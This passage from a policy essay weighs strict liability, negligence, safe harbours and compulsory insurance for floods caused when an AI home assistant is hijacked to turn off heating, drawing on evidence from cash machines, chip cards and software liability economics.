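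In principle, courts could correct for this by raising the damages. If a company pays for only one flood in ten, making it pay ten times the harm would restore its incentive to prevent them. But that would mean awarding $1 million for a $100,000 flood, and courts usually reserve punitive damages for much worse conduct than leaving out a confirmation step. Better logs would be a less drastic solution, since they would let more owners prove what happened.

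Shavell cites older estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. If so, paying out the remaining $20 under strict liability would cost about another $20, ten times the difference between the device maker's total of $23 and the best possible $21. Negligence should lead to fewer claims, but each one costs more to resolve because the parties also have to argue about whether the defendant took enough care, so it isn't clear in advance which rule would be cheaper to run.

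### If a company can't pay, or an owner can't judge the risk

Liability loses much of its effect on a company that can't pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls such a company "judgment proof". Suppose all the floods happen in one night and the solely liable platform can cover only 5% of the damage. A confirmation step that costs $10 would then save it only 5% of $60, or $3, so it would have no financial reason to add one. A thermostat maker in the same position would save $4 by spending $3, which is barely worth doing. A provider with billions of dollars would keep its full incentive.

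Competition could replace liability if buyers knew how safe each product was, but few owners can judge this. Suppose a thermostat with a minimum temperature costs $3 more but cuts the owner's expected loss from $100 to $20 a year. Informed owners would buy it, and other makers would have to follow. An owner who thinks the expected loss is only $2 a year would value the minimum temperature at $1.60 and choose the cheaper thermostat. Shavell points out that people who underestimate a risk won't ask for a generous warranty either, because it looks overpriced to them.

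Negligence also leaves part of the cost out of the price. If both companies take care, the price includes $13 for precautions but not the remaining $8 of expected loss. An owner who thinks floods never happen and values voice-controlled heating at $15 a year will buy it, although its full cost is $21. Under strict liability the price includes the remaining loss, so that owner wouldn't buy it. This is an advantage of strict liability, but it matters less than preventing floods in homes that do connect their heating.

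### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

The best-known evidence that liability affects security comes from cash machines. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson compared how American and British banks responded in the early 1990s when customers denied making a withdrawal. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud. British banks generally insisted that their systems didn't make mistakes, and that the customer was lying, had forgotten, or had been robbed by a friend or relative.

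False claims by customers, the usual objection to the American rule, cost the average bank only an estimated $15,000 or so a year. Anderson credited the rule with encouraging American banks to adopt encryption and video cameras. British banks had less reason to look for problems. Their branch staff turned complaining customers away, and without central records of complaints the banks couldn't see patterns of fraud. Dishonest employees also knew they were unlikely to be caught. Britain's government initially said that errors affected at most two transactions in three million. During a court case that estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000, but he was an expert for the customers suing the banks.

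Moore reports in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* that British banks had higher fraud losses per person than American banks despite similar technology, but gives no figures. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that liability caused the gap. Anderson's account of the missing complaints is more useful for the home because it shows how a loss that always falls on the customer can stay out of a company's statistics. If a platform never pays for a frozen pipe, it has no reason to investigate whether its assistant caused the damage.

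Moore also divided online crimes reported to the FBI by who usually pays. In 2023 victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually aren't, such as investment scams. That comparison exaggerates the effect of liability, because victims whose banks refund them have less reason to report a loss, and an investment scam can take a person's life savings, which card fraud rarely does. The trend is somewhat better evidence. Between 2021 and 2023, reported losses fell by nearly a third where intermediaries were usually liable and rose by over 70% where they weren't. Criminals may have moved to crimes that banks had less reason to stop.

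Moore's own case is closer to the invented one. Moore mistakenly approved a fraudulent $789.99 PayPal request and reported it the next evening. PayPal closed the case after 18 minutes because it had found "no unauthorized use", although the payment took more than another day to clear. Similarly, a platform could find a normal command from the owner's account in its log and stop investigating.

Moore argues that liability should go to whoever is best placed to prevent the loss, even if someone else is more to blame. An intermediary also has to be able to see what is happening. A money transfer company often doesn't know what a payment is for. Similarly, a provider selling a general model may not know that the model controls a boiler, but the thermostat maker always knows.

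### Chip cards

A change to American card payments in October 2015 was much closer to a deliberate experiment. Until then, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Under the new rules, the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop couldn't read chips. If both had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. This worked much like a negligence rule with a very clear standard, because the loss fell on the party that hadn't installed a specified part.

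It was very effective at getting shops and banks to install the part. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed reported in February 2025 that the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card spending in which both the card and the terminal used the chip rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

The effect on fraud was mixed. On debit networks that traditionally use a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents per $100 spent in person in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it fell from 9.0 cents to 6.6 cents by 2017 but had risen to 9.1 cents in 2021. Counterfeit fraud in France and Australia was about 0.1 cents.

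Visa (2019), which had promoted the change, reported that by March 2019 the dollar value of counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded and by 62% across all American shops. These results are much more favourable than Hayashi's but don't necessarily contradict them. Visa's figures cover only its own network, include credit cards, and stop in 2019, while Hayashi's cover only debit cards and run to 2021.

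Hayashi suggests that criminals got around the chip by copying data from a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal would read the stripe. American banks also mostly left out the PIN, which protects a stolen card. Fraud with lost and stolen cards on networks like Visa and Mastercard nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100.

The liability shift was more reliable at changing who paid than at reducing the loss. By 2021, in-person fraud on those networks cost shops 7.9 cents per $100 and banks 4.3 cents. If lawmakers exempted any platform with a confirmation step from liability, nearly every platform would probably add one, and some of these steps would probably be as easy to bypass as the one in the notification attack on Gemini. Lawmakers would do better to require a result, for example that no remote command can make a house cold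 enough to freeze its pipes.

Protecting one target can also send criminals to another. In many countries, card fraud moved online after banks introduced chips. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found a gradual rise in online fraud in America, but no surge. One likely reason is that fraud in shops was still easy enough. If thermostats became secure, someone who wanted to damage homes might use an electric heater or a door lock instead.

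### Economic models of software liability

The most relevant theoretical work on software is less favourable to liability than the banking evidence. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, compared three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay users' costs of installing security updates, and setting a minimum standard. The results depend heavily on the frequency of zero-day attacks, in which attackers exploit a flaw before the vendor has released an update.

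When zero-day attacks are common, they found that making the vendor liable for losses doesn't improve overall welfare, even if the vendor has time to make its software safer. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a summary of this work, explains that the vendor may invest more in security but also raises its price to limit how many users it might have to compensate, so some people who would have benefited from the software go without it. If updates are also fairly cheap to install, the best policy is to have the vendor pay part of the installation cost. When zero-day attacks are rare, a security standard can work better than making the vendor liable for either losses or installation costs.

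Prompt injection fits August and Tunca's case with common zero-day attacks quite well, because no update removes the weakness from an AI model. Their findings therefore count against making model providers pay for every loss, but much less against making the thermostat maker liable. Their analysis concerns software whose unpatched users raise the risk for everyone on the network, and it includes no separate device with a cheap limit that works whatever the software does. A higher price isn't always harmful either. In Shavell's competitive market, a price that includes the expected damage discourages only people who value the product at less than its full cost.

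The proposal on updates is practical for homes. A platform could give a discount to customers who turn on automatic updates, or install urgent updates itself when the owner isn't using the heating. Either measure would improve security more than arguing after the flood about whether the owner should have read a notice.

### Strict liability for AI companies

Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility for harm, but that companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to it. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) supports strict liability for some AI harms.

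The $65 total under sole liability on the model provider is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because the worked example considers only floods. A hardened model would also protect door locks, heaters and the owner's email. If hijacked assistants caused at least $22 a year of other damage per home and hardening halved that too, hardening would be worth its $15 even in a house with both other precautions. The provider is also the company most likely to be able to pay, and it can set conditions for the platforms that use its model. Shavell recommends making a solvent company liable for a poorer one whose behaviour it can control, much as a large contractor can be liable for its small subcontractors.

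This argument fails for a model that people download and run at home, because its developer can't set conditions, check the thermostat or withdraw the model. Yao warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or lead companies to move to places with more lenient laws. Ryan Calo told Axios that even without strict liability, liability for negligence can push AI makers towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

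Strict liability is reasonable for a provider that sells a model for controlling homes and decides who may connect to it. For general models, negligence seems better. Neither rule is a substitute for strict liability for the thermostat, which in the example prevents more floods at a fifth of the cost of hardening.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has met a written standard. Software companies might need one because deciding case by case how much security is enough would be slow and would require expert witnesses in every lawsuit, according to Resilient Cyber's summary of a proposal by the cybersecurity law scholar Jim Dempsey. With a clear list of dos and don'ts, a small platform would know in advance what it had to do.

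In the worked example, a safe harbour that required a minimum temperature from the device maker and confirmation from the platform would produce the best total, $21. If the standard omitted the minimum temperature, device makers would be protected from liability without one, and the total would be $50. The people who write the standard therefore need to know nearly as much as a court setting the standard for negligence, and companies have a strong reason to lobby for a standard that requires only what they already do.

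A safe harbour can also become outdated, as the chip terminals did once criminals learned to damage the chip. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting the standard expire after two or three years, or by treating compliance as strong evidence of care but not a complete defence. A company that knew criminals were bypassing its confirmation step shouldn't keep its protection just because the step was still on the list. These changes would give companies less certainty, but still much more than they have under ordinary negligence.

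### Compulsory insurance and whether insurers improve security

Compulsory insurance would help owners collect from small companies, but it could improve or weaken security. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), insurance makes a company more careful if the insurer can check its precautions and charge less for good ones. Otherwise, the company pays the same premium whatever precautions it takes, and insurance makes it less careful.

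An insurer can test one thermostat and learn how the whole product line behaves. It can check a confirmation step nearly as easily. A model is much harder to assess because its test results depend heavily on how the attacker adapts. Insurance would therefore give device makers and platforms clearer incentives than it would give model providers.

Weil and colleagues want compulsory cover for some uses of AI and expect insurers to reward safety with lower premiums, pointing to the discounts that motor insurers give careful drivers. But motor insurers have millions of past accidents to learn from, and nobody has reported a flood caused by a hijacked assistant. Insurers have shown little sign so far that they know how to price this risk. Many personal cyber endorsements are still sold at 2018 prices, and business insurers don't usually reject a claim just because the software was outdated.

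A requirement to insure would also have to forbid exclusions for generative AI, or companies could comply with policies that didn't cover the flood. Some insurers might then stop offering cover, because one failure could lead to thousands of claims. A government could cap the compulsory amount, but the companies would then bear the rest of a large loss and might not be able to pay it.

### Making the home insurer pay first

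Under a rule like the one Britain adopted in 2018 for self-driving cars, the home insurer would pay for the flood and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This is the quickest way to compensate the owner and the neighbour. But if insurers didn't pursue the companies, the companies would have no more reason to prevent floods than if the owner bore the loss.

Insurers are better at pursuing companies than owners are, partly because they can hire one expert for many claims and spread the legal costs. They can also judge security on the owner's behalf. In the worked example, a minimum temperature reduces expected claims by $80 a year, so an insurer could offer a large discount to customers whose thermostats have one, and makers would compete to qualify. At the earlier example's risk of $2 a home, the discount could be at most $1.60, which wouldn't cover the $3 cost of the feature.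 But a minimum temperature also keeps pipes from freezing after faulty updates and simple mistakes, and an insurer pays for that damage too, so the real discount could be larger.

### Open source and small makers

DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) lists among the open questions whether liability should cover open-source software and whether it should depend on a company's size. The worry about open source is justified. If a tenth of Home Assistant's 2.28 million households let an assistant control the heating, and the project were solely liable for the $40 annual loss per home that remains after confirmation, it would owe about $9 million a year. Volunteers who give software away can't recover that money through its price. They would probably drop support for heating controls or stop working on the project altogether.

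Exempting volunteer developers from liability costs little if the thermostat maker remains liable. In the worked example, making the device maker solely liable leads to a total cost of $23, which is $2 above the best result, and a minimum temperature works the same whether the command comes from Google or from a volunteer's code. The exemption costs much more in a house with an old thermostat that has no minimum temperature, because a confirmation step there would save $60 a year. Volunteers may still add that step, since some already write safety features without any threat of liability, and a company that sells a hub containing their code would have its own reason to pay for the work.

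An exemption for small thermostat makers would be harder to justify. They sell a physical product, and building in a minimum temperature costs them little. If only large makers were liable, a small competitor could leave the feature out and charge $3 less, and owners who can't judge the risk would buy the cheaper thermostat. Compulsory insurance could still force some useful small firms out of business, as Shavell warns, particularly if insurers charged every new company a high premium. If insurers charged less for any thermostat that passed a simple freezing test, a small maker could stay in the market by making a safe product.
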